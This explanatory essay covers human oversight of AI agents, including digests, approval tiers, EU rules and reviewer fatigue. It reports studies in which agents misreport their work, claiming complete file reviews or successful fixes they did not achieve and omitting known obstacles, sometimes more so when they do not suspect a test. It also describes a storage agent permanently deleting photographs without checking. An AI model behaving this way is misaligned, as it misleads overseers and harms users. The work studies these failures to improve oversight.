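A log may contain text from a web page or email with instructions meant to mislead an AI reviewer. Shah and Kathrotia therefore prefer fixed rules wherever possible and use models only for questions of meaning, such as whether a condensed conversation still contains the user's constraints.

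A fixed rule could have flagged every file the storage agent deleted without opening. This would have put the photographs on a list for the owner, but somebody would have had to think of the rule beforehand. The list would probably also have included many real duplicates, and the owner would have had to pick out the photographs.

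## Digests and summaries

The owner of the surveying firm read the agent's digest, a short report that the duplicates were gone, and never opened the log. Most people overseeing long runs will do the same, because a digest takes seconds to read and a log can take hours.

Writing a digest involves selecting which events to include and compressing the description of each. Either step can lose the fact that mattered. Reporting the lower bill without the deletions would have been an error of selection. The agent mentioned the deletions but made an error of compression, calling the files "duplicates" when it had established only that they shared names. A reader can find a missing event by comparing the digest with the log, but a wrong word is harder to catch this way because every deletion it describes does appear in the log.

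### The argument that a digest preserves awareness

The case for relying on a digest has three premises:

1. The digest contains every fact that would change the overseer's decision.
2. The overseer reads and understands it.
3. Its claims are true.

If all three hold, someone who reads only the digest will make the same decisions as someone who reads the whole log. The argument assumes there is still something to decide. A morning digest could not have undone the deletion, but a good one might have prompted the owner to check the camera's memory card for the photographs before the next job overwrote them.

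The first premise is the hardest to satisfy, because whether a fact would change a decision depends on what the overseer wants and already knows. Matching by name would be a minor technical detail to a firm whose files all have unique names, but it would have alarmed this owner. The agent knew it was matching by name but not why that would matter to the owner, who was unaware of it.

An agent's digest can include the fact that reveals its worst mistake, even if the agent is unaware of the mistake. The agent needs to know only that the fact might matter. It can report that it compared names and opened no files, just as a surveyor can record which reference point a measurement relied on without doubting that point.

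A long run contains many facts that might matter, and including them all undermines the second premise. The figures below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Items in the digest | Chance that the crucial fact is included | Chance that the reader notices it if included | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 20 | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| 100 | 100% | 15% | 15% |

The complete digest does worst. Better ordering could help more than changing the length. If the 20-item digest put the crucial fact near the top, so that 85% of readers noticed it, the overall chance would rise to 68%.

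### Three studies of people checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find an agent's mistakes when given different accounts of its work. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web and runs code. Its trace shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each of the three studies had only 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

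In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. Excluding runs that hit technical errors or ran out of time, one of nine attempts to order a pizza ended with the wrong result, as did five of ten attempts to list the tuna appetizers on a website. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which showed three items in the cart when there were only two.

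The third task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of twelve attempts got it wrong. The agent's most common error, made six times, was to estimate the youth price after failing to find it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI raised it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

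Participants found the trace repetitive and wordy, and many looked at it only if the final answer seemed odd. Their standards also shifted as they went. The three people who noticed that aquarium prices vary by day wanted different calculations, such as the average price or the highest. These shifting standards are another problem for the first premise, because nobody can select facts relevant to a preference the overseer has not yet formed.

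For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of shorter account by hand, each linked to annotated screenshots:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A citation summary explained the answer in prose, with links to the evidence.
- A specification listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet, ticked or unticked, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

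Participants imagined returning to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full trace.

| Account | Success on wrong answers | Success on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 successes out of 23. Each account also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had the easier ones. People took longest with the specification, partly because they went back to the original trace more often, and that extra checking may explain some of the difference.

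Participants' comments are another reason to take the specification seriously. Participants praised its list of assumptions, and two used the list to find errors. One preferred the specification because it showed what the agent could not find, whereas the other accounts conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

The third study tested a redesigned interface that put the specification beside the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption brought up the relevant text and screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Twelve new people used this interface and the original trace to judge answers, half of which were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

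| | Original trace | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but they did not catch more errors. Accuracy rose slightly, only because people accepted two right answers that had been rejected with the original trace.

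The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people felt less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That unease is useful because it might prompt someone to look again or ask a colleague, but it disappeared with the new interface. However, each figure for accepted wrong answers comes from only 11 judgements, and the data are compatible with anything from a negligible rise in confidence to a very large one. The saving in time is uncertain too.

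Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed it as met. Access to a browser may also have reduced the difference between the two conditions, because many participants simply did the task themselves. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

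### Why a reasonable process misleads

When people in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." People had the lowest success rate on wrong answers with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently.

The trouble is that a sensible process is nearly as common among wrong answers as among right ones. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and that the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then raises the chance that the answer is right from 50% to

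0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

Now suppose the agent estimated a missing figure in 2% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Learning that it estimated a figure lowers the chance that the answer is right to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.30), or about 6%. These percentages are invented, but they show why one line about an estimated price can be more useful than a diagram of every step.

A summary of the process mostly describes the plan, but many errors occur when the agent carries it out. The storage agent listed the folders, identified duplicates, deleted them and confirmed that the bill had gone down. The owner might have followed the same four steps, but the agent made its mistake in how it identified the duplicates.

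A digest that leaves out the process doesn't work either. Participants felt lost when the specification separated facts from the steps that produced them. Some, like the fruit fly researchers, found errors by noticing that the agent had skipped something they would have done. A digest therefore needs to describe the steps where a different choice would have changed the result.

### When the agent writes its own digest

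The agent usually writes the digest of its own run, so the digest can repeat the agent's mistakes. Agents also leave out problems that appear in their own records, and sometimes claim to have done work they did not do.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured this by asking agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to read in one run. They prompted each agent to report how it had scoped its review, and compared the report with the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

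Even by this generous standard, the agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report was misleading because the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't disclose that it had skipped files. The table shows four of the twelve models, with 100 runs each.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
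|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 usually misled by leaving the gap out and seldom made a false claim, while Claude Opus 5 either disclosed the gap or denied it. Checking only for false statements would therefore make Grok-4.6 seem much more reliable than it was.

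The false claims also hid missed defects. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file. Telling agents to split the work among subagents made reviews more complete, but most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

An AI model sorted the reports into categories, and several of the agents now have newer versions. Agents may also be more likely to cut short long file reviews than other tasks. So the 80.4% is a poor guide to how often agents mislead in general, though it is strong evidence that their claims of completeness need checking.

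*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what they established, so some of these claims may still have been true.

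Yang and colleagues separately analysed 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted or corrected. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. In one case, an agent repairing a database added code to create some missing tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction for creating a table when it saw that the instruction began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, so a reader who checked only for the change would have found nothing wrong.

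Handling a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of the agent's working time. This analysis covers only challenged claims, and those nobody questioned may have caused more trouble.

The problem persists in the newest models. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that in two tests the two models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's description of these obstacles as known, so the models left out information they had. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

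That is encouraging, because any developer can easily write instructions. But OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, the results will understate how much it omits in real use.

During long runs, the harness often condenses the earlier part of a session, which creates gaps that no instruction about honesty can fill. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it acknowledged that each round of condensing can lose details, such as why a fix failed. A final digest written after several rounds is a summary of summaries. To address this in Codex, OpenAI lets the model keep notes and search the earlier text, so it can recover a lost detail if it searches for it.

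A second model can check a digest before anyone reads it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that finds the records relevant to each claim in a report and judges whether they support it. On 419 of the real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed problems and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. Telling the checker which kinds of mistake to look for seems to help a good deal.

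In principle, such a check could have caught the storage agent's error. The log recorded a comparison of file names but not of contents, so there was not enough evidence to call the files "duplicates". A checker could have noticed this without knowing anything about the firm's camera.

### Two digests of the same night

Here is a digest that the storage agent might plausibly have written, with invented figures:

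> The clean-up is complete. The agent reviewed the account, found the duplicate files and removed them. The monthly bill should fall by $12. No errors occurred.

Only the word "duplicate" is false. "Removed" is true, but the owner can't tell from it that the files can't be recovered. "No errors occurred" is true in that the storage service carried out every command, but an owner would naturally take it to mean that nothing went wrong.

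The second digest describes the same run:

> The agent permanently deleted 1,860 files, none of which are in the recycle bin. It treated files with the same name as copies, without opening any of them. The largest group was 212 photographs, IMG_0001 to IMG_0212, from the folder "Mill Lane". The folder "Quarry Road" has files with the same names. The agent did not check whether another copy of "Mill Lane" exists. As a result of the deletion, the monthly bill should fall by $12.

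This version takes less than 20 seconds to read and gives the owner a fact they know enough to find alarming, though it doesn't identify the mistake. An agent that knew nothing about the camera could have written it. The file names matter because someone who would skip over "files with the same name" may immediately recognise IMG_0001 as a reused number.

The second digest could still fail. An owner who looked first for the new bill might stop reading after finding it, and an owner who had never noticed how the camera numbers its files would see nothing odd.

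### Rules for writing a digest

A digest should list irreversible actions first, whether or not the agent considers them important. The harness can identify many of them by type, such as permanent deletions and sent emails, so this rule doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. It also puts the items that most need attention where a hurried reader is most likely to see them.

The digest should state the assumptions behind the result, starting with those that led to an irreversible action. Asking an agent to list its assumptions may not be enough, since the storage agent didn't treat matching names as an assumption. It is better to ask the agent what evidence it relied on for each irreversible action and what it did not check. The agent can answer that without suspecting a mistake.

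Failures and gaps need their own place in the digest. "Not checked", "not found" and "found to be false" mean different things, and a single unticked box would not distinguish them. For the aquarium task, the digest should have stated that the agent could not find the youth price and had used an estimate. When the work covers a known set of items, a count such as "read 31 of 40 files" is better than "reviewed the files", because the reader can see the gap and software can verify the number.

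Descriptions should stay close to what the agent observed. "Same name" is safer than "duplicate", and "the tests passed" is safer than "the feature works". This takes few extra words and leaves the inference to the reader, who may know something the agent doesn't.

Each claim should also link to a record that the agent did not write. Hasan and Biswas, whose work Yang and colleagues cite, recommend tying status reports to the commands that ran, the file changes and checks of the resulting state. Some parts of a digest can be produced without the agent.

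| Part of the digest | Best source |
|---|---|
| What the agent deleted, sent or changed | The harness's log, checked against the service that carried out the action |
| Which files the agent opened | The harness's log |
| Which commands failed | The error messages in the log |
| What the agent assumed | The agent, with a second model looking for gaps |
| Whether the task succeeded | A direct check, such as the next storage bill |

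The last row shows the limit of checking outcomes. The storage bill fell, as the owner had asked, but the owner had not thought to say that the photographs should be kept.

Links to evidence can also give false assurance. In the second study, some people trusted a wrong answer merely because it came with evidence, and some did not look at every screenshot. A tick that only repeats the agent's claim makes this worse, so a digest should reserve ticks for facts that software has verified independently and label the rest as the agent's account. The owner could then open one or two of the links for irreversible actions each morning. For the 212 photographs, the link should open a picture from each folder side by side.

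## The value of being informed without the power to block

By the time the morning digest arrived, the surveying firm's owner could no longer save the folder from deletion. Some people would conclude that even an excellent digest would have given the owner news rather than oversight. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Overseeing an action means being able to affect whether it happens or how much harm it does.
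2. Someone who is only informed of an action cannot affect whether it happens.
3. Someone who cannot affect whether an action happens cannot affect how much harm it does.

This argument fits the "mere observer" that Sterz and colleagues describe, who can only watch harm happen. But its last step is wrong whenever people can limit the harm afterwards. The argument also covers only a single action, whereas most overseers are responsible for an agent that will act again.

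### What people can do with late information

If an agent sends customers the wrong invoices, a firm that finds out can send corrected ones. This kind of repair is possible only if the harm can be reversed. For example, a surveyor can't replace lost photographs of a site after builders have dug it up.

People can still be compensated for damage that can't be repaired, provided whoever pays knows who was affected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* mentions a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The operator may have a complete record of such an action while the passenger receives no notice of it and has no way to request a correction. The passenger then gets no compensation, because nobody else would ask for it and the passenger doesn't know enough to ask. Money is also a poor substitute for some losses, such as the privacy of medical records.

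An overseer can also change what the agent may do next, or stop using it. The owner could have banned permanent deletion after the first bad night. Such changes don't help with a decision that comes up only once. If an agent sells the firm's only van for half its value, a new limit on sales comes too late.

Other people can learn from the case too. If the agent's maker heard about the photographs, it could warn every customer whose camera reuses file numbers. The law only partly supports this. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents when they can establish a causal link to the system. That link is hard to establish for agents because harm may come from a combination of the model, its tools and its settings. Providers must investigate, but they have no specific duty to report their findings, so people outside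 the company may never learn of them.

All these replies hold only if the informed person has some power, even if not over the action in question, or can reach someone who does. An employee who is only allowed to read reports, and whose warnings nobody answers, exercises no oversight.

The replies also depend on somebody reading the reports. Suppose the storage agent runs once a month for a year and permanently deletes one irreplaceable folder each time, until the owner corrects its faulty method. The owner spots the fault whenever they read carefully. The table compares a digest that arrives after each deletion with an approval prompt that arrives before it.

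| Chance that the owner reads carefully each month | Folders lost with a digest | Folders lost with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| 0% | 12 | 12 |

If the owner gives the prompt and the digest equal attention, the prompt saves at most one more folder on average, because either one lets the owner fix the method for good. Reading either one more often saves far more folders. But if the agent runs only once, the prompt can save the only folder at risk, while the digest can save nothing. A veto is therefore worth most for rare, irreversible actions, while a report can do nearly as well against a mistake that an agent keeps repeating.

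### How the EU AI Act separates awareness from power

The AI Act places most of its oversight duties on providers, who develop an AI system, and deployers, who use one in their work. These duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Many agents fall outside this category, and the storage agent almost certainly would.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a system so that its overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

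| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Awareness |
| 14(4)(b) | Remember the tendency to rely too much on its output | Awareness of one's own habits |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret its output correctly | Awareness |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Power |
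| 14(4)(e) | Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Power |

Monitoring and interpreting correspond roughly to perception and comprehension, the first two of Endsley's levels. No clause mentions predicting what the system will do next, although understanding its limits would help people do so. This omission matters little for software that scores one loan application at a time, but it matters more for an agent, whose next step may cause harm. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the clauses more broadly for naively assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse what it does.

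None of the five clauses requires a person's consent before the system acts. Article 14 requires consent only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second check for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the provider's duty to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. None of these articles specifies how often anyone must read the logs. Deployers must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions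 for use", so how much they read depends largely on what the provider wrote there.

The European Commission's *Article 26* does, however, require deployers to act on what they learn late. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The Act therefore makes withdrawal, one of the replies above, a legal duty. Deployers must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

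The same article requires notice to people who have no veto. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at their workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them. Both groups can complain to a national authority, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that some are entitled to an explanation. The Act doesn't give them a right to sue, though other EU laws may.

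### When these duties apply

None of these four articles is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Some systems will have longer to comply. According to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the rules cover a system already on the market when they start to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

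The amendment also weakened companies' duty regarding AI literacy among their staff. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must support its development.

### Alerts and kill functions in algorithmic trading

European financial rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have both awareness and a veto, and they are far more specific than the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the UK kept after leaving the EU, requires a firm to monitor its algorithmic trading in real time, with systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in every market where it trades, though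 it cannot recall a completed trade.

The European Commission connects the two requirements in its preamble to these rules, reasoning that a kill function is effective only if the firm always knows which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for an order. Knight Capital's staff lacked this knowledge in 2012.

The rules also cover employees who notice a problem but cannot stop it. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Firms must periodically test how staff with enough authority reach one another in an emergency, including outside trading hours. The trader in charge and a separate risk control function must both monitor the trading, and the risk control function must not report to the trader.

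For some purposes, awareness without a veto satisfies the rules. Firms must run a surveillance system that looks for signs of market manipulation, and its alerts may arrive at the start of the next trading day. The trades are done by then, but the firm can still investigate them by replaying its orders and report suspicious ones to the authorities.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | Trading rules |
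|---|---|---|
| **Learning of a problem during use** | Overseers must be able to monitor the system | Alerts within five seconds |
| **Stopping** | A stop button or similar procedure | Immediate cancellation of unexecuted orders |
| **Learning afterwards** | Logs kept for at least six months | Next-day alerts and a replay of orders |
| **Reaching someone with authority** | Overseers must have authority | Firms must test their contact channels |
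| **People's ability** | Competence and training | Training and regular evaluation of skills |

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, treats trading as algorithmic even when a trader authorises each order, if the algorithm has determined details such as price or quantity. The same reasoning applies well to approval prompts, where a person's approval at the end doesn't turn the machine's decision into their own. ESMA also expects a firm that uses another company's algorithm to be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Many businesses that rent an AI agent would benefit from the same ability.

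### The missing test of awareness

Neither set of rules requires anyone to check that an overseer is aware of what a system is doing. A provider could comply with Article 14 by supplying a very good display, even if nobody looks at it. The five-second limit in the trading rules applies to how quickly a computer raises an alert, not how quickly a person understands it.

The trading rules come closer, because they require firms to evaluate staff skills regularly and to have risk and compliance staff who are skilled enough to follow up automatic alerts. But a trader who passes an evaluation can still miss an alert months later. ESMA's expectations about AI also concern general knowledge. According to Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

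Records of human involvement don't establish that the review was careful. For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires the log to identify the people who verified each match, but the entry shows only that two people confirmed it, not how closely they looked. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and a log of their approvals would have looked just as complete.

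Lawmakers have some reason to avoid regulating what overseers understand, since a person's understanding at a given moment is hard to prove, and a duty to prove it might produce little except paperwork. A periodic drill would be more practical. A firm could plant a fault, time how long someone takes to halt the system, and ask them what they believed was happening. Trading firms already have to test their business continuity arrangements every year and could add the drill to those tests. The technical standards for the AI Act could also require it, since many of them were still in development in July 2026.

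### The moral crumple zone

A more troubling objection is that informing people without giving them power can harm them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system by letting a person take the blame.

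Passi and Singh apply the idea to the users of AI agents, arguing that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them the authority or resources to supervise. When users give an agent a task, they also give it discretion over how to do the task, and they may then have to answer for choices they neither made nor saw.

If the surveying firm's agent had notified an assistant who had no permission to stop it at 1 a.m., the photographs would still have been gone in the morning. The notification would only have shifted the blame to the assistant, because a record would show that the assistant knew.

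This is a good argument against sending reports to people who can do nothing with them. It is less clear how often users of agents are blamed this way. Passi and Singh present such blame as a risk, but their laboratory cases show only how hard it is to notice an agent's errors.

Keeping people uninformed would not protect them either, because an employer can just as easily blame an overseer for failing to ask. A good record can be the overseer's best defence, since without one they would have only their word. It might show that the prompt described the folder only as a duplicate, that the alert arrived after the deletion had finished, or that the assistant's account had no permission to press stop.

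The record protects the overseer only if it includes what they were shown and when, and if they can obtain it. An employer who controls the log may produce the entry showing that the assistant opened the message and leave out the one about permissions. Passi and Singh therefore recommend that organisations require access to incident records, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures. They also recommend assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to act on what they find. However, *When Agents Act Unwatched* cites research in which record-keeping meant to create accountability raised concerns about surveillance and met with resistance.

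### From visibility to accountability

Agent builders publish much more about how they record actions than about how anyone can challenge those actions or repair their effects. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents about agents, most of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six clearly showed where a person or rule could stop an action, two showed how to recover from a mistake, and one showed how to contest an action. Builders may have controls they don't describe, so these counts cover only what is public. The paper argues that a log is only evidence, and that accountability also requires somebody who can question the people responsible and demand a correction.

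Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, examined whether government offices are set up to do this. They interviewed six officials from six German agencies: three federal, two state and one municipal. In these agencies, separate units for areas such as data protection and cybersecurity had considerable authority, including the right to veto projects. Project teams consulted them at particular events, such as when a project started, used a new kind of data or added a feature. Oversight generally ended once a unit gave its approval.

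The units with a veto therefore learned little about a system after approving it, while the staff who worked with it every day were in a better position to notice problems. The veto also gave some interviewees a reason to tell reviewers less. They described the approval process as adversarial and said they reduced a project's scope before showing it to the reviewing unit.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that continuous oversight turns visibility into accountability. An agent produces too many events for staff to refer each one to a separate unit, so the departments that use the agent need to do much of the oversight themselves, with some central supervision. Schmitz and colleagues recommend designing the controls with non-technical officials, in the terms those officials use at work. Interviewees who had worked on mixed teams of project staff and reviewers reported more successful projects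 and smoother oversight.

Six people recruited through one course on AI cannot represent German government, let alone other countries. The interviews also dealt mainly with existing digital projects, so the conclusions about agents are partly the researchers' inference. That inference is plausible because agents keep choosing new methods after approval.

Giving this work to operating departments could create new moral crumple zones. The interviewees described colleagues with heavy workloads and limited digital skills, who saw overseeing imperfect tools as another burden. An official who has to watch an agent on top of a full caseload, and cannot suspend it, would be easy to blame for failures they could do little to prevent. Article 26 would entitle overseers of high-risk systems to authority and support, but public bodies may have until August 2030 to provide these for systems already in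 use.

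## Choosing which actions need approval and which need only a report

The storage agent's owner would have needed half the night to answer 400 detailed prompts, but the firm lost a site's photographs because the owner answered none. Whoever sets up an agent has to choose a level of oversight between these extremes by deciding which actions need a person's approval, which go ahead with a message, and which need only a log entry.

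### Three tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts an agent's actions by their impact and reversibility.

| Tier | Which actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Low-risk and reversible | The agent acts freely |
| Notify | Medium-risk | The agent acts, and the operator learns of it |
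| Approve | High-risk or irreversible | The agent waits for a person |

A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers before any action runs. If nobody answers an approval request in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

A second page, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets agents read without approval but requires one person's approval for even a low-risk change, and something stricter for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. An agent that makes 200 small, reversible edits a day would need no approvals under the first scheme and 200 under the second. The second page also warns that too much review leads people to approve actions without checking them, which might happen at a firm that required approval for every low-risk change.

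### What decides the tier

Reversibility matters most, because it determines whether a person can still do anything useful after reading a report. The size of the harm has to count separately. Taking a shop's website offline is reversible but could be very expensive on the busiest day of the year, while permanently deleting a temporary file the agent made a minute ago harms nobody.

Whether an action reaches beyond the user's own systems also matters, because it can harm people who didn't agree to the risk. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set Claude Code's automated check not to approve messages to other people.

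The last criterion is how clearly the user asked for the action. In Anthropic's example, "force-push this branch" authorises an agent to force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" does not. Software developers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues also considered whether a request fitted the task.

Clarity is harder to put into a table of tiers than the other criteria because it depends on the user's words as well as the action. Fixed rules can detect a deletion but cannot determine whether "cut the bill" covers it. A language model can try, but AWS advises against relying on a model that has read the same untrusted material as the request, since text planted in a web page could cause it to rate a dangerous action as safe. One compromise is to let the model move actions only to a stricter tier. A planted instruction might still stop the model from raising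 the tier, but it could not lower the tier set by the fixed rules.

Sorting actions one at a time also misses violations spread over several permitted steps, such as the leaked invoices that Hossain and colleagues describe. A limit on totals helps with a simpler version of this problem. For example, an agent could move one file to the recycle bin without approval but need approval to move 5,000 in an hour.

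Users who set their own tiers may put most actions in the approval tier, as people who wrote standing rules did in Yan's experiment. The rule writers blocked a smaller share of the agent's unrequested actions than people who answered a prompt for each action, by about 20 percentage points. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead under the standing rules, so the protection an approval tier gives depends on how well the person answering judges each request.

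### When a prompt is worth its cost

Suppose an action has a chance *p* of causing harm that would cost *H*. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pH*. If it does ask, the harm gets through only when the reviewer misses it. With *d* as the chance that the reviewer catches it and *c* as the cost of asking, the expected loss becomes *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + *c*. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if

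*p* × *H* × *d* > *c*.

If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10,000 of damage, its expected damage is $10. Suppose that asking for approval costs $1 in time and delay. In the tester experiment by Anthropic, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, a prompt prevents about $1.70 of expected damage early in the session, so the agent should ask, but only about $0.50 after 50 prompts, when it should not.

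Needless prompts can therefore make necessary ones cost more than they are worth. Suppose an agent asks about 50 trivial actions and then about ten like the one above. The trivial prompts cost $50 in time. If they also lower the reviewer's catch rate from 17% to 5%, the value of the last ten prompts falls from $17 to $5, which is less than the $10 it costs to answer them. Without the trivial prompts, the last ten would be worth asking. The real decline in the catch rate may be smaller.

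The same arithmetic helps to choose between a prompt and a notification. A notification helps only with the share of the harm that somebody can still undo. If that share is 90% and readers catch 17% of problems, a notification about the same action is worth $1.53. If reading it costs 20 cents, the net benefit is $1.33, compared with $0.70 for the prompt. For a permanent deletion, the share is zero, so a notification cannot save that file.

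The rule leaves out a good deal:

- It deals in averages. A firm that a $10,000 loss would bankrupt should pay more than $10 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of it.
- Some harms have no agreed price, and some fall on people who have no part in the calculation.
- Nobody knows *p* exactly. The storage agent, which took the photographs for duplicates, would have put it near zero.
- It treats each prompt separately, although each one may affect how carefully people read the next.
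- It ignores other safeguards. If software has already reviewed the action, *d* should count only what a person would catch afterwards. In Anthropic's comparison, that was 6 commands in 1,053, which would make a prompt on top of the check worth about 6 cents.

An organisation can at least estimate *d* by planting known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, and measuring the share that reviewers catch. The result is an estimate for those reviewers and that type of error.

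### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when each prompt makes the reviewer less reliable. A guard, which is software that scores an action's risk, sends every action above some threshold to a person. That person catches everything until they reach a capacity of *C* reviews. Each further review then costs two percentage points of reliability, down to a minimum of 20%:

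reliability at review *n* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

Turan applied a formula to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Under this formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
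|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, asking about every action is worse than asking about roughly two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue formula, not from observing people. It also depends on the guard being somewhat able to tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. If the guard chose at random, asking more often would always catch more dangerous actions in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one in five. Extra prompts make oversight worse when they are mostly about harmless actions and use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones.

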